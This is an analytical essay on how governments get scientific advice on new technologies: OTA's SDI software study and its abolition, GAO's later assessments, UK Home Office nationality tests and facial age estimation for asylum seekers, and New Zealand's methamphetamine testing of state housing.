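Most large software systems become dependable as people use them and fix the faults they find. Supporters of SDI, including Buchsbaum, pointed to the long-distance telephone network as proof that huge, complex software could work. But a group of Bell Labs engineers told Congress that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when first added to the network, and that new software had about one error per thousand lines. Telephone engineers could reroute calls while they repaired a fault, but a missile defence would have to work in its first battle.

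OTA listed seven features that dependable systems tend to have: heavy use, a predictable environment, failures with minor consequences, stable requirements, well-understood predecessors, a simple design and disciplined development. The telephone network had all seven. The proposed missile defence lacked the first five, and it was too early to judge the other two. The requirements would be especially unstable because the Soviet Union could force changes by altering its weapons, and engineers would have to test the system again after every change.

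Backup systems can cause failures too. The space shuttle had four identical computers that voted on critical calculations, and a fifth with different software in case the others failed. On an early launch attempt, the backup could not synchronise with the other four, and NASA postponed the flight 20 minutes before lift-off.

The SDI office replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. It said the military had already deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis air defence without complete system tests. OTA answered that Aegis had faced less stringent demands and had not yet fully proved itself. But it accepted that both superpowers already relied on nuclear forces that nobody had tested in war. Soviet planners could not be certain that an American defence would fail, and that uncertainty might deter them. OTA thought the risk of failure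 might seem acceptable in a first phase that would not change the nuclear balance much, but not if the United States meant to base its strategy on the system.

The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* listed OTA among critics who said that workable software was not feasible. OTA had said only that nobody had shown that the technology would work, as it had found with polygraph screening, and that in this case nobody could show it before the system was needed.

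The study also found that the satellites would be vulnerable to nuclear-armed rockets launched from the ground. The SDI office said it could protect them. OTA found that neither the office nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such defences in space, a situation in which each might gain by striking first.

The Defense Department did not clear the whole study for publication. OTA gave Congress the secret version in August 1987, but the public version did not appear until the following year, without its last three chapters, on countermeasures and the survival of the satellites. OTA printed those chapters' tables of contents and summarised their conclusions, and complained that the department's position "stifles rational public debate". The SDI office had helped OTA get the other chapters released. According to The Harvard Crimson, the defense secretary's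 office had also held back a study of beam weapons by 18 physicists, although security reviewers had cleared it and the head of the SDI office had urged its release.

OTA gave Congress options ranging from deploying the available technology soon to returning to the more limited research that preceded Reagan's speech, but did not tell it to cancel the programme. The government never deployed the system, and the Clinton administration ended the initiative in 1993. There is little reason to credit OTA with this. Even before the 1988 study, Congress was giving the programme less money than the SDI office wanted, and the collapse of the Soviet Union later removed the main threat.

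### The decision to end its funding

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders announced that they would abolish OTA as part of a drive to shrink the government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, said that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor (renamed the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, in 2004). He also said that OTA had "done a good job".

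Some Republicans tried to save OTA's work. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts and money to the research service, a plan that would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The House voted to transfer OTA's functions there, according to a Senate committee report. The committee objected that the two bodies worked so differently that a merger would harm the research service. The transfer did not become law, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995, according to OTA's *The OTA Legacy*.

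The wish to cut spending explains why OTA closed in 1995 better than it explains why Congress chose OTA for closure. Houghton's plan would have saved about a third of the money and kept OTA's work going. The claim that OTA duplicated other agencies' work was also weak. The Senate committee rejected it in the case of the research service, and Congress later had to build up a similar capacity at GAO.

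Resentment over missile defence probably made OTA a more attractive target. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that its work on SDI was "pernicious and distorted", and a 2004 article in The New Atlantis said the main reason Republicans opposed reviving OTA was the belief that it was biased. But Republican opinion varied. Orrin Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review OTA after Carter's paper, and two years later quoted its polygraph study in support of his own bill. Peha suggested that because Democrats had dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence, Republicans would have had grounds to distrust it even if every report had been fair.

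The most common criticism of OTA was that it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said its reports often came well after Congress had made its decisions. Full studies commonly took 18 months or more, although OTA presented the polygraph study to Congress within eight months, and the Defense Department caused much of the delay to the public SDI report. Slowness cannot have been the decisive reason for abolishing OTA, because the complaints were old. In 1979, a Democratic senator, Jim Sasser, told OTA that colleagues accused it of producing mediocre studies that gathered dust in a warehouse, and Congress went on funding it for another 16 years.

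OTA also had few members of Congress who needed its work. Committee chairs could order full assessments, while ordinary members could only ask for smaller pieces of work. When the Republicans took over in 1995, the Democrats who had ordered most of OTA's recent studies lost their chairmanships. The House did not formally appoint its members to OTA's board that year, leaving only the senators. Congress could abolish OTA by ending its funding, without repealing its statute. The drive for cuts created the opportunity to do so, and OTA's narrow base of support is probably the main reason it did not survive.

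### The Government Accountability Office as successor

In 2001 Congress told GAO to spend up to $500,000 on its first technology assessment, as a trial, and GAO chose to study the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints and facial recognition, at the border. The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO assessments between 2002 and April 2020, about as many as OTA typically finished in a year.

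Attempts to build something larger failed repeatedly. In 2004 the House rejected a proposal to spend $30 million on a science and technology centre at GAO, and bills that would have given the agency a legal mandate for such work did not pass. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final budget left it out. A review that Congress had commissioned did not evaluate a revival. Michael McCord, a member of the review panel, explained that after 25 years he doubted Congress would sustain a new office. The Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) proposed a successor called the Technology Assessment Service.

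In January 2019, GAO announced a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. It began with 49 staff and planned to reach 70 by the end of that financial year and eventually 100 to 140, about the size of OTA. But the team also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating costs. It gives members of Congress quick answers as well as long reports, which addresses an old complaint about OTA. In one recent year it provided more than 90 technical consultations, according to GAO (2025). Some critics doubt that an agency of auditors can do all that OTA did, because GAO's reports offer fewer policy options and it has fewer subject experts.

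GAO's work on AI includes a 2021 framework for auditing AI in federal agencies and a 2025 assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI. In these, GAO offers good practices to agencies and policy options to Congress, but does not judge whether a particular system should go ahead.

GAO's auditors have given more direct negative advice. In 2013, they examined a programme in which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, trained officers to look for signs of fear, stress or deception. The programme had cost about $900 million since 2007. GAO found no good evidence that officers could spot dangerous travellers in this way. It cited reviews of more than 400 studies, in which people detected deception at about the rate of chance or slightly better. It recommended that TSA limit funding until it had evidence that the method worked.

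The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, rejected the recommendation. TSA kept using behaviour detection, but on a smaller scale. In 2017, GAO found that TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs on its revised list. By then TSA had moved its specialist officers into ordinary screening jobs. GAO had no power to stop the programme, but unlike OTA, it could recommend a cut and later check what the agency had done.

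### Pressure on the auditors and the science advisers

In 2025, House appropriators proposed a deep cut to GAO's budget. According to MeriTalk, GAO's head, Comptroller General Gene Dodaro, warned them that he would have to cut at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the staff, and that this would reverse the build-up of scientific expertise that Congress had asked for. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, which argues for reviving OTA, reported that GAO's technology assessment work could disappear.

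Congress did not enact the cut. GAO's budget for 2026 was about $812 million, almost the same as in 2025, but flat funding still meant fewer staff. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), GAO asked for $860 million to support 3,210 staff, about 10% fewer than at the end of the 2024 financial year. Orice Williams Brown presented the request to the Senate in April 2026 as acting comptroller general. The president nominates the permanent comptroller general, usually from names that a congressional commission recommends, whereas OTA's board chose its director.

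The executive branch has meanwhile lost many of its outside science advisers. Federal agencies have long relied on committees of mostly unpaid experts, under rules that Congress set in 1972. Agencies sometimes accept a committee's advice against a project. In Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, said that one of his committees had advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly agreed. Meza said the committee's independence had left it free to say no.

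The Trump administration ended more than 100 independent advisory panels in 2025, mostly because of an executive order that February, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 at science agencies alone. The White House said the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", but did not explain individual decisions. A 14-member committee on long COVID never met. NASA says it merged its committees instead of abolishing them.

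The administration also replaced or dismissed advisers on bodies that still exist. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and appointed several critics of vaccines. A federal judge later found his actions improper, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Trump administration moves to dismiss members of the National Science Board* (Riddle, 2026) reported that 22 members of the board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, received dismissal emails in April 2026. The White House cited a Supreme Court ruling on how presidents must appoint officials and said it wanted Congress to update the board's statute. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, told NPR (2026) that if the ruling did apply, firing the members would not fix the problem.

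Presidents of both parties had replaced advisers before. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the first Trump administration dismissed members of the clean air committee, the Biden administration replaced the members of that committee and of the agency's science board in 2021, and the second Trump administration dismissed both groups in January 2025. The Biden and second Trump administrations each said they were undoing their predecessor's interference, according to Michigan Public (2025).

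## Chief scientific advisers in the UK Home Office: tests of asylum seekers' nationality and age

Most British ministries have their own chief scientific adviser, so a department that wants to use a new technology employs someone who should be able to judge it. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, had one in September 2009, when its UK Border Agency began testing asylum seekers' DNA, hair and fingernails to find out which country they came from. The agency called the project the Human Provenance pilot.

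The UK Border Agency suspected that some Kenyans were claiming to be Somali, because people fleeing the war in Somalia had a stronger case for asylum. It already paid companies to judge from applicants' speech where they came from, and it wanted a further test for the people it still doubted. Tutton, Hauskeller and Sturdy (2014), in *Suspect Technologies*, trace the idea of using DNA and isotopes to a murder inquiry. In 2001, police found a boy's dismembered body in the Thames. His DNA suggested that he was West African, and the isotopes in his bones pointed to part of Nigeria. Will O'Reilly, who led the inquiry, later retired from the police and managed the agency's pilot, which the Foreign Office paid for. According to Cheng (2009), no other country used genetic tests in this way.

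### What DNA and isotopes can show

One part of the pilot checked families' claims with a well-established test that compares two people's DNA to see whether they are parent and child. Scientists objected only to the other part, "country of origin" testing, which tried to infer nationality from one person's body.

Genetic ancestry tests look for variants that are more common in some populations than in others. They can show that a person probably shares ancestors with people who now live mostly in a certain region, but not how recently those ancestors lived there, where the person grew up, or which state issued their passport. Ancestry is an even poorer guide to whether someone is Kenyan or Somali, because ethnic Somalis live on both sides of the border. The geneticist David Balding said "genes don't respect national borders", according to The Scientist's *UK scraps nationality DNA-testing*.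 The agency also lacked Somali data to compare its samples with, because war had prevented detailed genetic research in Somalia. It collected information on Kenyan populations instead, which was useless without knowing how far Kenyans and Somalis overlap genetically.

Isotopes are forms of the same chemical element with different weights. Their proportions in soil and water vary from place to place, and people absorb them through food and drink. The proportions in teeth reflect where someone lived as a child, those in bones reflect where they lived over several years, and those in hair and nails reflect only the last few months. Many places have similar proportions, so the method is better at ruling out a location than at identifying one.

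The detectives in the Thames case had bones to test, but the Border Agency could take only hair and nails, which would reflect a Somali refugee's recent months in a Kenyan camp or on a smuggler's route, and perhaps a diet of imported food aid. The results could even count against a genuine refugee. Tutton and colleagues point out that the agency usually treated time spent in another country as grounds for refusing asylum, because it assumed the person could safely return there.

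The pilot could not have shown whether the tests worked, because the agency did not know the true nationality of the people it tested. Tutton and colleagues suggest that it should have used volunteers who already had asylum. That would have been fairer to the people tested, though it would still have relied on earlier asylum decisions being right.

The agency described the tests as voluntary and told applicants that a refusal would not harm their claim. But it also told them that it would record the refusal and show it to the officers and appeal judges deciding the case.

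### The pilot's suspension and end

Scientists, journalists and members of parliament attacked the UK Border Agency's nationality tests within weeks, and the agency suspended them in October 2009. It had planned a 12-month pilot whose results would inform real decisions. On 20 November it restarted the tests as a shorter study, with anonymous results that officers could not use in asylum cases, according to *UKBA's Human Provenance Pilot Project* (2010), the agency's reply to a freedom of information request.

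It is not clear whether the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, Paul Wiles, saw the plan before the launch. He had held the post since 2002, reported to the department's most senior official and was the senior adviser to ministers "on all matters concerning science", according to Hansard (2004), the parliamentary record. Scienceline's *Can DNA Tests Reveal Nationality?* (2009) reported a statement he made about the pilot in October 2009, after the criticism had begun. When asked for the internal and external comments that led to the suspension, the agency did not mention him and answered only that it had addressed stakeholders' concerns. Either the department began a scientific trial on refugees without consulting Wiles, or his advice did not prevent a trial that outside specialists rejected almost at once.

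The Human Genetics Commission, which advised the government on genetics, did carry out a review. It raised objections about ethics, consent and the science in December 2009 and met officials in February 2010. The agency called the meeting positive and said it had answered the commission's concerns.

Testing ended on 31 March 2010. The Home Office disclosed that the agency had tested 38 people for country of origin and carried out 198 family tests on 76 family groups. The agency promised to publish an evaluation that autumn, but later decided, without giving a reason, not to take the nationality tests any further or spend money on evaluating them.

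Outside scientists probably deserve most of the credit for stopping the tests, since the suspension came so soon after their criticism. Without an evaluation, however, the department never had to accept that the method was unsound. It said it would consult experts if it ever resumed the tests. It also claimed that the pilot had deterred people from applying, because asylum claims fell while it ran. That claim is weak, because applications had already been falling for years. Security agencies defended the polygraph in a similar way.

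### David Nutt and the rules on advisers' independence

The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt, another of the department's scientific advisers, in the same month that the Border Agency suspended its nationality tests. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a committee of outside experts that ministers must by law consult before changing a drug's legal class. The government had moved cannabis into a more serious class against the council's advice. Nutt criticised that decision in a lecture and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several members of the council resigned in protest.

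The government responded in 2010 with principles that let members of outside committees publish and speak to the press. Under the principles, a minister should normally meet a committee's chair before rejecting its advice. In return, advisers must respect confidentiality and accept that ministers may weigh things other than science. Neither side should "act to undermine mutual trust", a phrase loose enough that a minister could still use it against an adviser who behaved as Nutt did.

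These rules protect advisers who disagree with a decision, but they do not require a department to ask for advice or to keep the committee that gives it. The drugs council is hard to abolish because an Act of Parliament created it, but most of the Home Office's other scientific committees have no such protection.

Departmental chief scientific advisers are supposed to make up for this from the inside. They meet as a network under the government's chief scientific adviser, so an adviser struggling to be heard can turn to colleagues in other ministries. A House of Lords committee found in 2012 that departments often consulted them too late. It also found that ministers had ignored or sidelined scientists on several policies, including the Home Office's identity cards, according to The Register's *Stop snubbing top scientists' advice, Lords tell MPs* (2012).

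### The age committee's advice on X-rays and scans

The Home Office next tried to get evidence of asylum seekers' age from their bodies. Many young people arrive without documents and say they are under 18. If immigration officers doubt this, they make an "initial age decision". They may treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and behaviour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". Anyone else goes to a local council as a child, and two social workers may then do a longer assessment based on interviews.

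If officers mistake a child for an adult, the child may have to share a room with adult strangers and may face detention and removal. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the officers' decision carries no right of appeal and can be challenged only by judicial review. An adult mistaken for a child may be placed in a foster home or a school.

This time the department sought advice in advance. Its chief scientific adviser commissioned the Interim Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee, whose report, *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age of unaccompanied asylum-seeking* (2023), recommended combining X-rays of the wisdom teeth and of the hand and wrist with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the knee and collarbone. The committee wanted to limit X-rays and eventually end them, because they expose a child to radiation for no medical benefit. It also said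 that refusing to take part should have no automatic consequences, which was more protection than the nationality pilot had given.

The committee's most important advice was that a test should assess only whether the age a person claims is possible. It should not be used to state how old someone is, or whether they are over 18. No method can establish someone's exact age, because children mature at different speeds and there are few data on the populations that most asylum seekers come from. If someone claims to be 17 and their collarbone has reached a stage that some 17-year-olds reach, the claim is possible, even if that stage is more common at 19.

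The committee was equally critical of the existing system. Nobody had measured how accurate the social workers' assessments were, and the committee called for urgent research. It mentioned estimating age from facial images only as an emerging method to watch.

A permanent committee replaced the interim one in late 2022. Its members included a forensic anthropologist, paediatricians, a medical statistician, a geneticist and a social worker. They reported to the chief scientific adviser, whose office also decided what happened to their work. A report they had written on DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that change with age, was awaiting review in October 2024 and was still awaiting the chief scientific adviser's review in July 2025.

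### The committee's closure and the choice of facial age estimation

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 was wary of X-rays and scans. Angela Eagle, the new minister for border security and asylum, told the co-chairs of the committee, known as AESAC, that she preferred facial age estimation, software that estimates a person's age from a photograph. At the October meeting, officials said they had no work for the committee at the time. Members asked what their role would be in the new policy, and officials agreed to provide false positive and false negative rates after testing, according to minutes that AESAC (2025) published more than a year later.

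The Home Office finished an internal test of seven algorithms in April 2025. Some members of the age committee discussed the results with members of the department's biometrics ethics group (BFEG), several of whom had concerns about how the department had validated the software (BFEG, 2025). At the ethics group's July meeting, its chair reminded members, after "a recent event", that information they received for their work was confidential. The 2010 principles allow this, so an adviser may be free to say little about an unpublished test.

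Two days later, on 17 July, officials told the age committee that it was closing and asked its members to keep this secret until ministers announced it. The minutes, which AESAC (2025) also released later, record two reasons. The department had set the committee up mainly to study X-rays and MRI, which ministers no longer wanted, and a spending review had made its cost hard to justify.

Members replied that estimating age from a face was a scientific method, and that the committee's original remit had listed facial ageing alongside X-rays. The classification matters because the Nationality and Borders Act 2022 requires ministers to seek scientific advice before they approve a scientific method for formal age assessments. That duty does not cover the officers' initial decision, where the Home Office plans to use the software.

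The committee had not told ministers to reject the technology. Members agreed that it had advantages, and the co-chairs found the case about cost and delay compelling. But they doubted how useful it would be on the current tests, questioned the statistics, and wanted the department to explain the margin of error to ministers and officers. They offered to write a review if officials formally asked for one.

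Days after that meeting, Eagle told the UK Parliament that the department would test facial age estimation and could, depending on the results, bring it fully into the system in 2026.

Tim Cole, the committee's medical statistician, later told Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, for its investigation *Asylum by Algorithm* (2026) that he suspected the department had closed the committee because its members "would have been quite damning". He and another former member also said that the department had not consulted them about the plans. However, the minutes show that members had discussed the test and raised concerns about it, though they do not record a formal request for the committee's advice on whether to adopt the technology. The department's explanation is also plausible, because ministers had dropped X-rays and scans months earlier. Even so, it disbanded its specialists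 when their advice would have been most useful. The chief scientific adviser's deputy said he hoped to keep their expertise, perhaps by moving members to other committees.

### What an error of two or three years means at 17

Facial age estimation systems are usually measured by their mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. The most widely used tests come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has about 11 million official photographs. For visa photographs, the best system's error has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1. The Home Office's public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), acknowledges that even the top systems are wrong by about 2.5 years on average around the ages of 16 to 18.

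An average error of 2.5 years would put a 17-year-old at 14 and a half or 19 and a half, and some estimates will be further out. If errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, a mean absolute error of 2.5 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 years (2.5 × √(π/2)). The software would then put 37% of people who had just turned 17 at 18 or over.

Shops and websites deal with this by setting a "challenge age" above 18, often 25, and asking anyone who looks younger for proof. On the same assumptions, a higher cut-off has these effects:

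| Cut-off age | 17-year-olds estimated at or above it | 22-year-olds estimated below it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 10% |
| 20 | 17% | 26% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 83% |

A cut-off of 25 would protect almost every child, but it would fail to identify most 22-year-olds as adults. A shop can accept that because adults can show a driving licence. Asylum seekers whose age officials doubt usually have no documents, which is why officials want the software.

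More accurate software would help, but not enough to make 18 a safe cut-off. Yoti, a British supplier, reports an error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. On the same assumptions, software with that error would still classify 27% of people who had just turned 17 as 18 or over.

Real systems also tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. The Home Office refused to release its April 2025 test, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a copy. The department had used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. The best-performing supplier's system estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18 on average. Errors for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa were double those for other groups. Errors for girls from the region averaged 4.6 years, enough for a 14-year-old to be classed as an adult. In 2025, officials questioned the ages of more sub-Saharan Africans than of any other group.

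About 500 people in the test had photographs from their first encounter with officials, which is when the Home Office plans to use the software. These photographs were routinely worse than later ones of the same people. The testers could not tell whether the poor results came mainly from the images or from the physical effects of trauma and travel.

In May 2026, the Home Office chose software from Cognitec, a German company. NIST had tested a Cognitec algorithm that April. The algorithm classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults in good photographs taken at immigration offices, and more than two thirds in the poorer ones that American border officers take with webcams. Under the bell-curve assumption, the figure would be about one in four. Jha attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked Home Office test, but it comes from Lighthouse's analysis of the NIST data. A higher cut-off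 reduces these errors but widens the relative gap between groups. With a cut-off of 18, a West African 16-year-old is more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult, and with a cut-off of 24, more than ten times as likely.

These figures are the closest public evidence on the product the department bought, but the British system may perform differently. The photographs are American, the Home Office may set a higher cut-off, and Cognitec may not be the "best-performing supplier" in the leaked test.

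### The Home Office's case and its critics

The Home Office argues that officers already make these decisions with much less evidence. It says the software takes seconds, needs no medical procedure and costs far less than scans. Unlike an officer's impression, it has known limits and gives repeatable results. Officers will use it only when they doubt someone's claim, and they will still make the decision. People whose age remains uncertain will still be referred to councils as children.

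The best argument for using AI to estimate age is that officials make enough mistakes now that an imperfect tool might do better. In the year to March 2026, about 6,400 people had their age disputed, and officials initially judged 43% of them to be adults, according to POST, the UK Parliament's technology assessment office. Of those judged to be adults between July and December 2025, 17% later turned out to be children. The chief inspector of borders found a much higher share, 22 out of 29, in a sample of earlier cases, but that figure covers only people whose cases a council later decided.

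Whether this tool would do so depends on how much its mistakes overlap with the officers'. Both judge age from the same face. Hunger and a sea crossing may make a boy look 20 to both, and the tool's estimate would then confirm the officers' mistake. The relevant test would compare officers working alone with officers using the tool, on people whose age is known from other evidence. The Home Office's guide reports no such comparison.

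Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, doubts that officers will overrule the software, because people tend to trust a computer over their own judgement. The British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border*. The age committee's 2022 advice points to a less risky use, which is to test whether the claimed age is possible. An estimate of 19 or 20, with an average error of 2.5 years, is compatible with a claim to be 17, so officers following that advice would have to let the claim stand. The guide instead describes the software as a way for officers to "test their judgement".

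In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026) called on the department to stop the scheme and publish its results by age, sex and country of origin. The department has instead commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review its tests and trials. This gives it an outside check on the statistics but does not replace the paediatricians and social workers on the old committee, who had warned that an accurate method could still be of no practical value. In October, *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026), a campaign by the legal group Foxglove, accused the home secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

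The Home Office is testing facial age estimation software throughout 2026 and now plans to use it at the border in 2027, a year later than Eagle had suggested. The contract, worth £322,000 over three years, began on 1 June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. The Home Office's guide does not give an error rate at which the department would abandon the plan.

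## New Zealand's chief science adviser and methamphetamine testing of homes

New Zealand's state housing agency used an exact limit, unlike the Home Office with its age-estimation software. From 2014, Housing New Zealand treated a home as unsafe if surface swabs showed more than 0.5 micrograms of methamphetamine per 100 square centimetres. But health officials had published that limit for cleaning up former drug laboratories, and in most of these homes people had probably only smoked the drug. In 2018 Peter Gluckman, the prime minister's chief science adviser, concluded that readings below 15 micrograms were very unlikely to harm anyone. The agency changed its limit the same day.

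### What a positive test meant for a tenant

Housing New Zealand was the country's largest landlord, with more than 180,000 people in its homes. According to its later investigation, *Methamphetamine Contamination* (2018), staff could order a test because of a neighbour's complaint, a police tip, a tenant's ill health or behaviour that looked like drug use. If the result was over the limit, the agency could end the tenancy on seven days' notice because the home was uninhabitable.

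The agency moved tenants it considered blameless to another state house. It did not usually rehouse those it held responsible. It suspended many of them from state housing for a year and billed them for testing and repairs. Staff needed "reasonable grounds" to blame a tenant, but not a finding by the police or a court.

A swab can detect methamphetamine on a wall, but it can't show who left it there. The agency could have dealt with this by testing every home before a new tenant moved in. It considered this in 2014 and 2015 but decided against it, partly because it might cost $21.2 million a year (all sums are in New Zealand dollars).

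The agency also sent tenants a letter telling them to move out immediately, although it was not a legal notice. In November 2017 the Tenancy Tribunal, which settles disputes between landlords and tenants, criticised the agency for still using the letter. The tenant in that case had asked for her test results but had not received them.

### How the laboratory limit spread

Traditional ways of making methamphetamine leave toxic solvents and other chemicals. Testing for each of them is expensive, so officials in several countries use methamphetamine as a marker. If cleaners have removed nearly all of it, they have probably removed the rest too. According to *Methamphetamine contamination in residential properties* (Gluckman, 2018), New Zealand's health ministry adopted the 0.5 limit for this purpose in 2010, copying it from an Australian assessment of drug laboratories. Smoking leaves only methamphetamine,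 so the reason for such a low limit does not apply to homes where the drug was smoked but not made.

In 2014 a would-be buyer of a state house in Whanganui told the housing minister that it had tested positive for methamphetamine. Housing New Zealand tested its other empty houses there, and only 4% were over the limit. It still decided to start testing for smoking as well as manufacture. The paper that recommended this to its executives did not discuss the effect on tenants. The agency did about 50 tests in the year to June 2014 and about 1,750 in the year to June 2017.

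The Tenancy Tribunal reinforced the mistake. In 2015 it rejected a tenant's argument that the guideline covered only laboratories. It also held landlords liable for letting contaminated homes even if they did not know about the contamination. In 2016 it awarded damages against Housing New Zealand over a home whose highest reading was 3.6 micrograms.

By then the agency had doubts. The consulting firm Deloitte told it that its response might be too strong or too weak. In June 2016 the agency asked Nick Kim, a toxicologist at Massey University, at what level harm became possible, and he said 12 micrograms, for infants. But three of the four scientists who reviewed his opinion did not fully support it, and Kim said that a much higher limit should not rest on one toxicologist's opinion. He suggested 1.5 micrograms for the time being, with the agreement of the health and environment ministries.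 The agency chose to wait for the health ministry and the national standards body instead.

The health ministry raised its guideline for homes where methamphetamine had been smoked to between 1.5 and 2 micrograms in October 2016, and a national standard set a single limit of 1.5 for all homes in June 2017. But in September 2016, Housing New Zealand told staff that they could end a tenancy over any detectable amount, because it was evidence of illegal drug use. A better limit alone would therefore not have protected every tenant.

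### Gluckman's review

Phil Twyford, the housing minister in a newly elected government, commissioned the review in December 2017. Two members of Gluckman's staff researched and wrote it, using existing studies and data. They consulted government agencies, foreign specialists and Miles Stratford of MethSolutions, a testing company. Five scientific experts commented on the report, but at least two of them, Kim and Jeff Fowles, were not new to the dispute. Fowles had co-written the 2016 study behind the health ministry's new guideline.

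The review compared two American estimates of a safe daily dose, each with a 300-fold safety margin. It combined them with a New Zealand model of how much methamphetamine a toddler would absorb through the skin and from putting hands and toys in the mouth. The modelled dose was 0.015 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day in an uncarpeted home with 0.1 micrograms on its surfaces, and it rises in proportion to the residue.

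| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| What the dose means | Safe to take every day for life | Lowest at which harm might first appear |
| Main evidence | A 1961 trial of weight control in pregnant women | Studies of pregnancy and development in animals |
| Daily dose per kg of body weight | 0.3 micrograms | 5 micrograms (lowest estimate) |
| Surface level that gives a toddler this dose, no carpet | 2 micrograms | 33 micrograms |
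| The same, with carpet | 1.4 micrograms | 23 micrograms |

The 2017 standard rested on California's estimate. Gluckman's threshold of 15 micrograms lies between the two, and he said that it still left a 30-fold safety margin, which the model supports. At that level, a toddler in an uncarpeted home would take in about 2.25 micrograms per kilogram a day. The lowest dose that had any effect on the pregnant women was 80 micrograms per kilogram a day, about 36 times as much. American doctors also prescribe the drug for attention disorders, starting six-year-olds on 5,000 micrograms a day, while a ten-kilogram toddler in the contaminated home would take in about 23.

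The figure of exactly 15 micrograms was chosen partly because a quick test already on sale in the United States detected levels above that. Gluckman wrote that tests with a detection level of 5 to 10 micrograms would be just as useful. Colorado's exposure model, which assumes a child wearing only a nappy and touching contaminated surfaces for 12 hours a day, gives a limit of 13 micrograms.

The chief science adviser found no evidence that residue from smoking methamphetamine had harmed anyone who later lived in the home, and the health ministry had no recorded cases of poisoning from such homes. But nobody had published a study of people living in homes where the drug had been smoked but not made, and he acknowledged that the lack of evidence did not prove there was no effect.

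Gluckman advised testing only where someone suspected a laboratory or very heavy use. He said former laboratories should still be cleaned to 1.5 micrograms, in case other chemicals remained. He also criticised a common method in which testers added up the readings from several swabs. Eight swabs of 0.2 micrograms each would total 1.6 and put a home over the limit, even though every surface was far below it.

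### Tenants affected and money spent

Housing New Zealand tested nearly 5,000 properties between July 2013 and May 2018, and 2,483 were over the limit in force at the time. Of those, 565 had a reading of 15 micrograms or more, so more than three quarters would have passed under Gluckman's threshold.

People were living in 1,214 of the homes that failed. The agency moved 264 of these households to other state houses, while 791 tenancies ended without rehousing. It suspended 275 of the 791 from state housing. Some of the 791 also had rent arrears or complaints against them, and some left voluntarily, so the tests alone did not end every tenancy. The agency could not say what had happened to most of these tenants.

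Housing New Zealand spent about $19 million on testing and $101 million on cleaning and repairs. It also charged 542 tenants about $6.8 million, an average of around $12,500 each, of which it recovered $112,000.

### The agency's apology and payments

As soon as Gluckman published his report on 29 May 2018, Housing New Zealand raised its threshold to 15 micrograms, cancelled suspensions, stopped collecting the debts and withdrew its cases from the tribunal. Twyford apologised to tenants within days and ordered an inquiry, according to the NZ Herald. Housing New Zealand wrote the inquiry report itself, under a committee of its board, and had a consultant review it.

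In the report, published that September, the board apologised and said its zero-tolerance policy had been wrong. It offered grants of about $2,500 to $3,000 per tenancy and refunds of any debts already paid, but excluded people convicted of making or supplying the drug in their homes. The agency described the grants as help with hardship and did not accept legal liability. RNZ's *Housing NZ to reimburse hundreds evicted on flawed meth testing regime* (2018) described one family that had lost its home and been ordered to pay $20,500. RNZ later reported that the payments would probably need a law change, and that people who had rented through other organisations might not qualify (*Meth Testing*).

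### Why the advice worked, and why it came late

The best evidence that Gluckman's position mattered is that Kim had given the agency a similar number two years earlier, in an opinion it had commissioned, and the agency set it aside. Gluckman's number came from a public report by a scientist who had served prime ministers of both main parties, and the agency said this gave it "the confidence it needs" to change the threshold. Staff could also put a single figure straight into their procedures.

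The adviser's direct line to the prime minister probably mattered less than which minister asked for the advice. Twyford, who asked for it, was responsible for the housing agency and had called for compensation while in opposition. Waatea News' *Compensation for flawed meth test regime* (2018) reports that he blamed the previous government for the policy, calling it a moral and fiscal failure. The advice also saved money, which advice to be more careful usually does not.

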